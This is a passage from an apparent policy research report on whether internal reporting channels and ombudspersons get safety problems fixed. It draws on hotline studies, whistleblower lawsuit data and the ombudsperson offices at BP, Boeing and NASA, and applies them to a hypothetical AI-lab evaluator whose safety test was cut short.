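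## Do internal reports get problems fixed?

A rise in reports can mean that a company has more problems or that its staff have become more willing to report them. The number of reports is roughly the number of problems multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. Suppose managers at an AI company cut short 100 safety tests in a year and staff report 10 per cent of them, or ten. The company then improves both its testing and its hotline. The next year managers cut short only 60 tests, a fall of 40 per cent, but staff report 30 per cent of them, so the number of reports rises by 80 per cent to 18.

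The opposite happens when staff are afraid to report. If managers cut short 150 tests and staff report only 4 per cent of them, the board sees six reports and may conclude that testing has improved.

A few people who send many reports can also distort the count. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025, but two people sent some 12,000 of them, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two people had sent over 14,000 the year before. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) puts that earlier year's total at about 25,000. The total therefore rose by 8 per cent, while tips from everybody else rose by more than a third.

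### Hotline use, lawsuits and fines

One way around this difficulty is to look at what later happens to companies that receive many reports. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic used for anonymous reports in 2025. The researchers could see each report's category, how long the company took to review it and how the review ended, but not what the reporter wrote.

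More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 16 per cent concerned business integrity (including bribery and falsified records), and 8 per cent concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7 per cent were about accounting, the one subject for which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a reporting channel.

Companies with more internal reports had less legal trouble afterwards. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an early version of the study, which covered about 900 companies. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9 per cent fewer material lawsuits pending in the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than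 five-sixths of the others do. Over three years, the company with higher use had 6.9 per cent fewer such lawsuits pending, or about two fewer out of 30, and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. The published version also linked more reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

Stubben and Welch think that managers who hear about problems early can deal with them before anyone sues. They also point out that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, when they would have faced more if the reports were simply a sign of worse behavior.

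It is harder to rule out that well-run companies may receive many reports because their staff trust them, and face few lawsuits because they behave well, even if the hotline itself fixes nothing. The companies with active hotlines were also more profitable, and companies with weak corporate governance were less likely to use theirs. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but they could not measure everything that makes a company well run, and nobody assigned active hotlines at random.

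Lawsuits and fines also leave out any problem that outsiders never discover. Nobody sues if the evaluator's company restarts her test, or if it persuades her to drop the matter and the model causes no visible harm. A company that is good at burying complaints could therefore have the same figures as one that is good at resolving them.

An older study came closer to measuring what companies do with reports. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, it covered nearly 200,000 reports at 500 organisations over four years. About 65 per cent were serious enough to investigate, and 46 per cent led to some kind of action, which could mean anything from a dismissal to a reminder about company policy. One of the two organisations behind the study, The Network, sold hotlines, so it had an interest in showing that they work.

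### What happens when someone uses the hotline

Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, tested company hotlines by sending questions to a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized listed American companies. The four questions each described a situation involving possible misconduct (manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment or discrimination) and asked the company what to do. He sent them by web form or email, spread over two months so that they would not look connected, and checked for replies after about two weeks.

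*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) found that a fifth of the companies it studied had at least one fault that hindered reporting, including dead phone lines, bounced emails and links to the wrong website. But only about 10 per cent of the companies failed to respond in time, so the common suspicion that hotlines exist only for show seems exaggerated.

A prompt reply can still be a bad one. Soltes (2018) reported in an earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, that companies with signs of weak internal controls tended to answer the question about the bribe by approving the plan without asking for details. Across the whole sample, 13 per cent of companies discouraged anonymous reports, and those with signs of weak controls were more likely to do so.

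Soltes could not test whether companies fix problems. His university's lawyers worried about misleading the companies, so he phrased the questions as hypothetical and never answered when a company asked for more information. His sample probably makes hotlines look better than they are, because it favored large companies, which are more likely to have a compliance department. He also gave companies more time to respond than the evaluator had. One company took three weeks to answer the bribery question, blaming a fault with its mailbox. If she had waited that long for advice about the stopped test, customers would already have been using the model for two weeks.

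A company can receive many hotline reports and still fail to investigate them properly. Soltes cites an account by an audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. The manager's team later found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same scheme to take company assets, which cost ADT over $100,000. He estimated that a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. The number of reports alone would have made ADT's hotline look effective throughout. Wells Fargo employees repeatedly used the bank's hotline to report that colleagues were opening fraudulent customer accounts, and officers did nothing.

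Directors may also take a report less seriously because it is anonymous. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research on members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts. These directors found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, even when the threat to the company's financial reporting was very serious. They devoted significant resources to the identical allegation when it came with a name. The difference was greatest when the allegation threatened the directors' own reputations.

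Attitudes may have changed since 2010, as anonymous channels have become routine. But if directors still react this way, the board is less likely to act on the evaluator's report when it is anonymous. Her team is also small enough that they can probably guess who wrote it.

### People whose companies did not listen

Much of what researchers know about retaliation comes from employees who eventually reported problems outside their company. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act. This law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the American government and keep a share of the money recovered.

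The employees who sued said that the company had ignored the problem in most cases, tried to cover it up in 10 per cent, and opened an internal investigation in only 6 per cent. More than a third said that the company dismissed them, and about 16 per cent said that it harassed them. Only 21 per cent reported no retaliation.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but a bigger problem is that employees whose companies listened had little reason to sue. Suppose that 1,000 employees report fraud internally and their companies investigate 900 of the reports properly. If nine of those 900 employees sue, and 50 of the other 100 do, only 15 per cent of the lawsuits come from employees whose reports were properly investigated, even though 90 per cent of all the reports were. The 6 per cent in the False Claims Act cases is therefore compatible with companies in general doing much better or just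 as badly.

The longer-term consequences were milder than the retaliation figures suggest. Dey and colleagues compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same companies. They estimated from neighbourhood incomes that whistleblowers lost about 8.6 per cent of their annual income, or $6,500, in the long term. They found no meaningful difference in measures such as divorce. An earlier study of 17 employees found that 82 per cent were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The contrast suggests that small collections of prominent cases can make the outlook seem worse than it is.

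The average whistleblower under the False Claims Act could expect a reward of about $140,000, more than enough to cover several years of lost income. An AI employee who reports a danger under SB 53 or the pending federal bill would receive no reward.

### From the first report to the last

Beri and Baker followed 30 whistleblowers from their first report to their last. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Six cases mainly concerned safety violations.

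Fifteen of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, and the other fifteen first went outside. By the last report, at least 25 had gone outside, so at least ten of those who started inside had given up on the internal route or added an external one. At least two-thirds of the 30 made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

Employers retaliated in 17 to 20 of the cases, depending on how one counts those with incomplete evidence. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 13 to 17 cases and helped it in five to nine.

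At least 12 of the 30 had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 13 had feared retaliation. Both figures could be much higher, because the sources often don't say what made someone hesitate. At least 14 had faced social pressure to stay quiet. Because all 30 eventually reported, their cases can't show which worry most often keeps people silent. Experiments are a better guide to what encourages reporting. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of such experiments, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report.

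Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful and famous cases. It leaves out reports that a manager quietly resolved and those that an employee made once and then dropped. The ten people who went on to report externally therefore don't show that two-thirds of internal reports fail. The sample does show that reporting is often a long process, in which the first recipient's response affects whom the employee tells next. Beri and Baker note that other research, without their bias towards famous cases, has also found that people turn to more independent recipients as they continue reporting.

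With only 30 cases, chance could also have affected the result. Among another 30 people drawn from similar lists, the share who first reported internally could easily be a third or two-thirds.

### Do internal channels keep concerns from regulators?

An internal channel could do harm if employees use it instead of going to a regulator and the company then ignores them. The amount of harm depends on how many employees the channel diverts from regulators, how many use it who would otherwise have said nothing, and how often the company acts on their reports.

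Suppose that 100 employees each know of a different danger. Without an internal channel, ten tell a regulator, which gets five of the dangers fixed, and 90 stay silent. If the company opens a hotline, 30 people use it, including six of the ten who would have gone to the regulator. The other four still go to the regulator, which gets two dangers fixed. The company must then fix three of the 30 dangers reported to the hotline to match the original five, so the hotline makes employees and the public safer only if the company fixes more than one in ten. People who get no answer may still go to the regulator later, as many of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers did, but by then the AI model may be on sale.

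Some people who report a problem internally go on to report it to the SEC. Soltes cites the agency's 2018 figure that 83 per cent of those who brought it allegations had first raised them internally. That figure probably covers only people who won awards, as AIWI's figure of three-quarters for 2021 does. The SEC's report for fiscal year 2025 gives no comparable figure, but it records awards to 48 people, a tiny fraction of those who send tips in a year. Winners also have a financial reason to report internally first, since doing so can increase their award. Critics of internal channels worry about employees who tell their company, get no result and stop there, and none of these figures covers them.

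In 2018, Stubben and Welch said they had found no link between hotline use and reports to regulators. If hotlines diverted many people from regulators, companies with busy hotlines should have had fewer outside reports. A later account in Security Magazine claimed that heavier hotline use went with fewer whistleblower reports to the federal workplace safety agency. But even a solid link would be ambiguous, because outside reports fall both when a company fixes problems and when it keeps them quiet.

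After Dodd-Frank introduced SEC rewards for whistleblowers in 2010, accounting reports made up a smaller share of all internal reports in the NAVEX data. This is consistent with the rewards drawing such reports to the regulator, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of reports increased. If a company receives ten accounting reports a year while its other reports rise from 990 to 1,490, the accounting share drops by a third even though the number of accounting reports is unchanged. This second explanation is plausible because personnel reports became relatively more common up to 2017, around the time of the #MeToo movement.

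Dey and colleagues ran a stronger test of whether rewards pull people away from internal channels. Three federal appeals court decisions made False Claims Act lawsuits more lucrative at different times and only in certain parts of the country, so the researchers could compare how lawsuits changed there and elsewhere. Where rewards rose, employees filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits, but the share who had first reported internally did not fall. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case, which suggests that the extra lawsuits were not frivolous.

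This evidence is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, but it covers only employees who eventually sued. The larger reward may have led some employees to go straight to court when they would once have told only their company, which would lower the share who reported internally first. It may also have led others to sue after telling their company, when they would once have stopped there, which would raise the share. These effects could cancel out, leaving the share unchanged even if the reward changed what employees did.

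Employees may also decide where to report based on how they expect the company to respond. An earlier version of the study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), found that only half of whistleblowers had reported internally before contacting the authorities. The share was lower at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. If employees can tell whether their company will listen, a bad internal channel diverts fewer people from the authorities than its critics fear, because those with the most reason to avoid it do so. But AIWI's interviews suggest that many employees at AI companies don't know how their employer treats reports.

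The law may also lead people to report outside the company. According to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*, the SEC suggested that part of the rise in tips it received in 2018 might be due to *Somers*, the Supreme Court ruling that denied Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report only internally.

*International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated* (Leeb, 2025) describes work by the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki, who disputes companies' long-standing argument that rewards undermine their compliance systems. He argues that whistleblowers tend to care about other people, so they want to stop the harm at once by telling someone who can act, even if waiting would earn them more. Leeb was an intern at a law firm whose founding partners specialize in whistleblower cases, and her article overstates what one study can prove.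 But Iwasaki's reasoning fits the False Claims Act results.

Very large rewards for whistleblowing might also keep safety flaws from being fixed. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model by two business researchers, Zheng and Nan, in which a manager discovers a safety flaw and decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. With moderate rewards, the manager shares the information. If the worker could earn a very large reward by reporting the flaw instead, the manager keeps quiet and the flaw remains. The model is untested against real companies, but the risk seems plausible at an AI developer, where managers already restrict what colleagues may know about new AI models.

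None of this research compares how many concerns reached a regulator before and after a company opened an internal channel, so it neither confirms nor refutes the fear that these channels divert concerns from regulators. The example of the 100 employees suggests that the more important unknown is how often companies act.

### From fraud to disputed technical risk

Fraud is easier to study than the evaluator's concern because investigators can usually establish whether it happened. A company that finds a thief can also stop the theft. But the evaluator's managers may agree with her about every fact and still think two stages of testing were enough.

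Soltes's findings on access probably apply to AI safety reports too, since a dead phone line obstructs a report whatever its subject. The audit committees' distrust of anonymous allegations might also carry over. It could even be stronger in a technical dispute, because a director who cannot judge the argument may want to know the expertise of the person making it.

Response rates apply less well to AI safety concerns, because a study that counts replies would score any answer as a success. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack were told that testing had to move quickly.

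Lawsuits and fines are an even worse measure. A court needs a breach of some legal duty and usually some harm, and a shortened test may involve neither. Suppose one in 20 disputed tests would have revealed a dangerous capability. A company that ignored ten such concerns in a row would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing nothing. Its managers could then sincerely believe that the people who complained were too cautious.

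The two kinds of problem also differ in timing. According to Association of Certified Fraud Examiners figures that Soltes cites, the median fraud had lasted 17 months when a tip exposed it, 24 months when external auditors found it and 36 months when the police did. By that standard an internal tip is a fast and valuable warning, and a company that acts on one can often recover some of the money. But the evaluator has a week, and the company cannot get the model's weights back if they are published or stolen after release.

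## What happened when hazardous industries appointed ombudspersons?

After fatal accidents, BP, Boeing and NASA all appointed ombudspersons to hear about technical dangers. BP's office is by far the best documented, because Congress, an offshore regulator and a former contractor all took an interest in its work.

### BP's outside investigators

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in March 2005. In March and August 2006, oil spilled from the company's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's North Slope. That September, days before a House committee was due to discuss the pipelines, BP appointed the retired federal judge Stanley Sporkin as ombudsman for its American workers. He started with a staff of two and a 24-hour call centre, according to Marketplace's *BP gets an ombudsman* (2006).

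In an interview quoted in Ombuds Blog's *Stanley Sporkin Answers Questions About Ombuds* (2011), Sporkin later explained that BP wanted to hear from employees who would not talk to their supervisors. He said these employees had been going to outsiders instead, who often saw no duty to tell the company and went straight to the authorities.

The office was an investigating ombudsperson, working from outside the company under contract, and did not follow the four principles of the organisational ombudsperson. It took complaints in confidence from employees and contractors and could launch third-party investigations, according to Associated Press' *BP considers ending whistleblower program*. It could also call on technical experts, which an AI company's compliance team may not have. When a longtime critic of the industry alleged that a BP employee had used water in place of anti-corrosion chemicals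 at Prudhoe Bay, Sporkin assembled engineers and attorneys to investigate, according to Petroleum News' *Former federal judge to investigate maintenance allegations against BP* (2007). By 2010 the office had five full-time staff and a budget for outside help, Neftegaz.RU reported.

BP paid for all this and decided whether to renew the contract. A company spokesman told Truthout that the contract's financial terms were confidential, so outsiders could not see how secure the office's funding was.

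### What BP's workers reported

In February 2010 Sporkin sent an account of his caseload to John Minge, BP's president in Alaska, who needed it for a reply to Congress. The journalist Leopold, in *BP's Ombudsman Gave Congress Wrong Information*, published its figures. The office had received 202 concerns since 2006, of which 112 came from Alaska:

| Subject of the Alaskan concerns | Number |
|---|---|
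| Harassment, intimidation, retaliation and discrimination | 35 |
| Personal safety | 25 |
| Process safety | 20 |
| Human resources | 11 |
| Material condition | 9 |
| Industrial safety | 5 |
| Leadership | 4 |
| Environment | 3 |

Just over half of the 112 concerns (59) were about safety or the condition of equipment. In the NAVEX records of ordinary company hotlines, workplace safety made up only 8 per cent of reports. An ombudsman with engineers may attract more safety concerns than a general hotline, but there are also more of them to report at an Arctic oilfield.

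The office sorted concerns into three levels. Level 1 covered the safety or integrity of a system, level 2 covered issues that could affect safety, and level 3 covered personnel matters. It had 57 open investigations, about eleven for each full-time member of staff.

Later in 2010 the total reached 252, according to ProPublica's *BP to shutter the safety watchdog despite rise in employee concerns*, which drew on figures in the Guardian. Concerns had almost quadrupled between the office's first year and 2009. BP counted 1,065 cases in its own worldwide reporting programme, OpenTalk, in 2006 and 742 in 2010, a fall of 30 per cent. Its workforce also shrank, so the fall per employee was about 15 per cent. Glenn Trimmer, a union leader at Prudhoe Bay, told the Associated Press that workers were afraid to use OpenTalk. Some may have switched to the ombudsman, but the OpenTalk figures are worldwide,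 so they can't show whether this happened in Alaska.

### A corroded gas line

Sporkin's letter described one success. A high-pressure gas line at Prudhoe Bay ran close to several housing camps. In the summer of 2008, according to the letter, someone told the office that BP would not inspect the line that year as planned because it had put off work the inspection required. After the office intervened, BP tested the riskiest sections by other methods and repaired several weak spots. In 2009 it sent an inspection device through the pipe.

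Paul Flaherty, an outside investigator who also worked with Sporkin, told Leopold that this account was wrong. Flaherty had taken confidential concerns from BP's Alaskan workers since 2002. Stuart Sneed, who worked for the contractor Acuren, had reported corrosion on the line in late 2005. Flaherty found that inspection results supported Sneed's report, and BP's managers in Alaska assured Flaherty that they would deal with the corrosion. He checked about every six months. By late spring 2008 the managers had made little progress, so he took the matter to Sporkin, and the two of them rated it level 1. Flaherty credits Sporkin's involvement with getting Robert Malone, a senior BP executive, to take the corrosion seriously.

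On either account, the office helped get a dangerous pipe tested and repaired. On Flaherty's account, managers had known of the danger for more than two years, and the evidence had changed little in that time. The main difference was that a former judge took it to an executive above the local managers. If the evaluator's managers refuse to restart her test, she would need someone who can take her concern above them within days.

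Acuren dismissed Sneed in 2007, after he had reported several safety issues, and he lost a costly legal fight with the company. Flaherty believed that the industry had blacklisted Sneed and feared that other workers had concluded that reporting safety issues was risky. Sporkin wrote that his office received more complaints about retaliation by contractors than about anything else. He had urged BP to address the problem as a whole, but his authority came from a contract with BP, and some contractors resisted giving his office information. AI developers also rely on contractors to test their models, so an ombudsperson at an AI developer could face the same difficulty.

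BP's workers disagreed about the office's value. Trimmer thought it had done some good and wanted it to stay. Marc Kovac, a mechanic with more than three decades on the North Slope, found Sporkin genuinely concerned but said the office seemed to exist to protect BP's financial interests. Sporkin reported that after workers complained that cuts in the 2010 budget threatened safety, BP reviewed the budget facility by facility and increased funding for projects. More than a dozen employees and senior officials told Leopold that it had not.

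### The Atlantis complaint

Kenneth Abbott had worked as a contractor on the engineering documents for Atlantis, a BP production platform in the Gulf of Mexico. In early 2009 he complained to the ombudsman that BP had illegally ended his contract because he had defended a colleague in a harassment dispute. In March he sent a second complaint, which said that the platform was operating without certain drawings that showed its equipment as built.

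In a written reply dated 13 April 2010, about thirteen months after the second complaint, deputy ombudsman Billie Garde confirmed one of Abbott's concerns, that the project had not followed its own execution plan (BP Office of the Ombudsman, 2010). Sporkin told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CBS News, that the plan required every document to be final and on board before production started, and that this "did not happen."

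In the rest of the letter, Garde pointed out that the plan was an internal document that no regulation required. Her office had not audited the platform's documents as a whole. Other people had raised the same problem before Abbott arrived and after he left, and his complaint had not changed BP's timetable for fixing it. She found that his complaints about the documents had not led to any action against him. Her office had recommended that BP do more to tell contractors how long their contracts would last, but did not yet know how BP had responded.

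BP had dealt with the broken plan by issuing a new document in April 2009 that made the existing practice official. Project staff would hand over only finished documents and keep the others on file, where platform staff could still consult them. An AI developer could likewise respond to the evaluator by amending its safety framework, as SB 53 allows, to match what it was already doing.

The federal offshore regulator, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), investigated separately. Its report, *BP's Atlantis Oil and Gas Production Platform* (2011), describes a disorganised database full of confusingly labelled drawings. But the platform's operators instead used separate packages of documents that a BP team including engineers had compiled before production began. BOEMRE therefore rejected Abbott's main claim and found no evidence that the disorder had created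 specific unsafe conditions. It did cite BP for failing to file drawings of changes to parts of the production safety system.

Abbott had also sued BP under the False Claims Act. The court ruled against him in August 2014, and he asked it to reconsider. In a motion published by Earthjustice, he argued that the court had wrongly assumed he never reviewed the underlying documents while at BP. BOEMRE's report did not end the argument over the platform. A lawmaker has accused federal investigators of suppressing safety concerns about it, according to House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Federal investigators suppressed safety concerns with BP Atlantis oil platform, lawmaker says*.

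The ombudsman's finding and the regulator's can both be right, because Garde's office asked whether BP had kept to its plan, while BOEMRE asked whether the operators had the drawings they needed. Similarly, the evaluator could be right that her company skipped part of its test even if the model turns out to be safe.

### The Deepwater Horizon and the end of the office

A week after Garde wrote to Abbott, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout set off explosions that killed eleven people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Most of those aboard worked for contractors such as Transocean, the rig's owner.

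The Deepwater Horizon's crew could have gone to the ombudsman's office, which accepted concerns from contractors and had handled complaints at two offshore platforms. One of those complaints arrived on Christmas Eve 2006 and concerned an operation planned for that holiday, so the office did sometimes receive urgent concerns. But nobody called about the Deepwater Horizon. "I sincerely wish someone (had called) us," Garde told the Associated Press. Because the office waited for calls, it could not tell whether the crew didn't know about it, didn't trust it, or saw nothing they thought worth reporting.

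The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2010) asked BP in May 2010 for copies of any complaints that workers had sent Sporkin about engineering at BP's deepwater projects. An organisational ombudsperson who destroyed working notes would have had little to hand over. An investigating office needs files to prove what it found, so workers who speak to it have to accept that Congress may request those files.

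BP had been thinking about closing the office before the blowout. Malone retired unexpectedly in early 2009, and two BP officials in Alaska told Leopold that his support for the ombudsman was part of the reason. Jeanne Pascal, a former lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said BP's main aim in talks with the agency in February 2010 was to replace Sporkin's office with a BP employee. She believed BP wanted to control what the government heard. A BP spokesman said the company had always intended to bring the work in-house once its internal processes were "sufficiently robust".

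BP extended the contract to June 2011 and said it would not extend it again. The office was apparently still open that August, and it is unclear exactly when it closed. EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014), which settled whether BP could receive federal contracts after its criminal convictions, required the company to maintain OpenTalk or a very similar program, with anonymous access at all hours. BP also had to send EPA, an ethics monitor and an independent auditor a yearly summary of significant investigations that began with calls to OpenTalk. Government-approved outsiders could therefore check some of the results, which BP's contract with Sporkin had not guaranteed.

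### Boeing's engineers and their two employers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing do part of the certification of its own aircraft, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing engineers known as unit members decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the safety rules, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2020, Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification, which also ordered a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and the delegation scheme. The panel delivered its report to the FAA in February 2024. Unit members can take a concern to an ombudsperson or use Speak Up, Boeing's company-wide reporting channel.

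The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and its workers over safety culture, and met employees who doubted they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024). Safety training and procedures kept changing, which confused people. Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says* reported that most employees could not show they knew the purpose or procedures of Boeing's safety culture efforts, and that the company had no clear channel for reporting safety concerns within a business unit. The panel warned that this confusion "may discourage employees from submitting safety concerns", as quoted in CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*.

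The most damaging finding was that the managers who set pay, promotions and discipline were usually also in charge of investigating safety issues, so a manager could end up investigating a concern from his own chain of command. OpenAI's published policy leaves a similar gap for AI safety concerns. An ombudsperson could steer an engineer away from such a manager, but only if she knew the office existed and trusted it to keep her name confidential.

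Boeing had already restructured the management of the delegated unit, which reduced the opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) reports that managers could still punish them through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs. Such retaliation is hard to prove because a manager can always cite performance as the reason.

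Boeing told CNN that it had taken important steps but that "there is more work to do". The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) says that by September 2024 the agency had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both) and was tracking each to completion. That year the agency also finalised a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The Senate Commerce Committee had pressed for one "with teeth" because the earlier standards were voluntary.

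In September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue some airworthiness certificates for new aircraft. The decision reflects the agency's view of Boeing's production quality, and is at most indirect evidence that engineers now feel safer speaking up. Repeating the panel's interviews would give better evidence, especially if interviewers asked unit members whether they had used the ombudsperson and what pay rise they next received.

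### NASA after Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email protesting the decision but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. On 1 February, the damaged shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

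The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined how managers had handled such concerns during the flight. It also described intense schedule pressure from an artificial deadline for delivering part of the International Space Station. BST, a firm NASA hired to help change its culture, summarized the board's findings in *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA*. According to that summary, the board concluded that NASA's history and culture had contributed as much to the accident as any technical failure.

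NASA already had an inspector general's hotline and the NASA Safety Reporting System, an anonymous channel for reporting hazards created after the 1986 Challenger accident, but neither had helped Rocha. In September 2003 the agency's head, Sean O'Keefe, told Congress that he would add an ombudsman for anyone who felt unable to use the existing channels, according to SpaceRef. He admitted that members of the accident board had seen a "retaliatory atmosphere" firsthand.

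NASA began its ombudsperson programme in 2005. It placed an ombudsperson at each of its centres and at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to hear concerns from civil servants and on-site contractors about safety, missions and how the organisation is run. These are organisational ombudspersons in the usual sense, and each reports to the head of the centre. NASA is not known to have published figures on how many safety concerns they hear, or an evaluation of what happens to those concerns.

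NASA assigned technical review to a separate body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which it set up after the accident. According to NASA's plan (2004), the center does its own testing and analysis of problems anywhere in the agency. An engineer whose manager dismissed a concern about a damaged wing could have independent experts calculate whether the damage mattered.

NASA's project management rules also let an employee formally dissent from a decision by asking for the disagreement to go on record. Both sides write down the facts they accept, their arguments and their recommendations, and send the document to the next level of management. If the employee disagrees with the result, she can take the matter as high as the agency's administrator.

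Formal dissent would suit the evaluator well because her managers would have to explain in writing why two stages of testing were enough, and someone above them would have to answer for accepting that explanation. But she would not be anonymous, and Rocha's unsent email suggests that some people will not put their name to an objection even when lives depend on it. An ombudsperson could help someone like Rocha decide whether to object, and perhaps take his request for pictures to the centre's director. Columbia was in space for 16 days, so there would have been time to do this.

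### Independence, power and access to the top

BP's office was the most independent of management. Its staff worked for Sporkin, a well-known former judge who did not need a career at BP. But BP could let the contract lapse, and it was deciding whether to keep the office while the office was investigating the company. NASA's ombudspersons answer to the head of their own centre, which gives them access to a senior leader but makes it awkward to raise a concern about that person's decisions. At Boeing, managers' control over pay and furloughs undermined the protection that any channel could offer.

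Power was arranged differently in each case. Sporkin's office could find facts and recommend repairs but could not order them. NASA separated listening from investigating, so an ombudsperson can stay informal while engineers elsewhere run the tests. Boeing's unit members have the formal power to decline to find that a design complies with the rules, so their ombudsperson needs authority less than a way to stop managers from punishing members who use that power. The evaluator has no such power, because no regulator has asked her to certify anything and she cannot hold up a release by withholding a signature.

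The ombudsperson's access to top management mattered most in the Alaskan gas line case, which moved forward when Malone took an interest. But that access depended on Malone, who left within a year. If a charter gave the ombudsperson a standing right to meet with the board, access would continue after an executive left.

### What can a few cases establish?

Disasters are too rare to show whether an ombudsperson prevents them. If an oilfield has a serious accident once in 20 years on average, and an ombudsperson would halve that rate, the chance of five years without an accident is about 78 per cent without an ombudsperson and 88 per cent with one. Five years without an accident are therefore very weak evidence of whether the ombudsperson helps. Even across 20 such fields, the expected number of accidents in five years would fall from 5 to 2.5, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

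Organisations also tend to appoint ombudspersons just after their worst years, so later years look better by comparison even if the office has no effect. They often make other changes at the same time. NASA also gained an independent engineering centre, and Boeing restructured its delegated unit, so any later improvement could have several causes. BP is a partial exception, because its deadliest accident of the decade, at Texas City, happened before the office opened, but the Deepwater Horizon disaster happened afterwards. This doesn't prove that the office failed, since it never received a concern about the rig.

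A well-documented case is better evidence about smaller steps, such as whether a reported hazard gets repaired. The gas line case shows that an outside ombudsman can get a known hazard fixed after local managers have neglected it, and that the person who reported it can still lose his job, as Sneed did. It doesn't show how often either happens. Accounts of the case differ. According to Sporkin's letter, the concern arrived in 2008 and BP responded that season, while Flaherty's account adds almost three years of delay. A log of when each concern arrived, who examined it and when the company acted would have settled the difference.

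## Does reviewing concerns together change safety culture?

In a collaborative internal review, the person who raised a concern examines it with managers and technical experts, and they try to fix the problem rather than assign blame. Such a review might get one test restarted, much as BP's ombudsman got one gas line repaired. Supporters hope such reviews will also improve the company's safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals. Nuclear sites and hospitals have tried related ideas for decades. Most of the evidence comes from studies without a comparison group, and two randomised trials in American hospitals found no clear benefit on average.

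### How one review could change a culture

Suppose the evaluator, her managers and two engineers from another team go through the test plan together and agree to run the third stage. The company's culture will change only if several other things happen afterwards:

1. Her colleagues find out that the company treated her concern fairly. Researchers can measure this by asking staff whether they know of a recent concern and what came of it.
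2. They expect the same treatment if they raise a concern. Staff surveys ask whether people feel safe speaking up and whether they think the organisation would act.
3. They report problems earlier. The best measure is the time between noticing a problem and reporting it.
4. The company fixes risks sooner. Its records can show how long each repair took and how many hazards reached customers.

The effect can shrink at each step. Suppose the evaluator has 100 colleagues. Perhaps 60 hear about the review, 30 of those come to expect fair treatment, and only 10 of those 30 report their next concern earlier. The company still has to act on what those 10 report.

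Confidentiality makes the first step harder, because colleagues learn nothing from a concern that an ombudsperson settles in private. A published summary without names would not hide the evaluator in a team of three, so she may have to choose between protecting herself and setting an example.

The number of reports is as ambiguous a measure for the third step as it is for hotlines. Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019) partly addressed this problem in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* by asking staff at six Swiss hospitals separate questions about how often they had a safety concern, raised one, and kept one to themselves. Someone with no concerns and someone who hides them both file no reports, but they would answer these questions differently.

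### Psychological safety and reported errors

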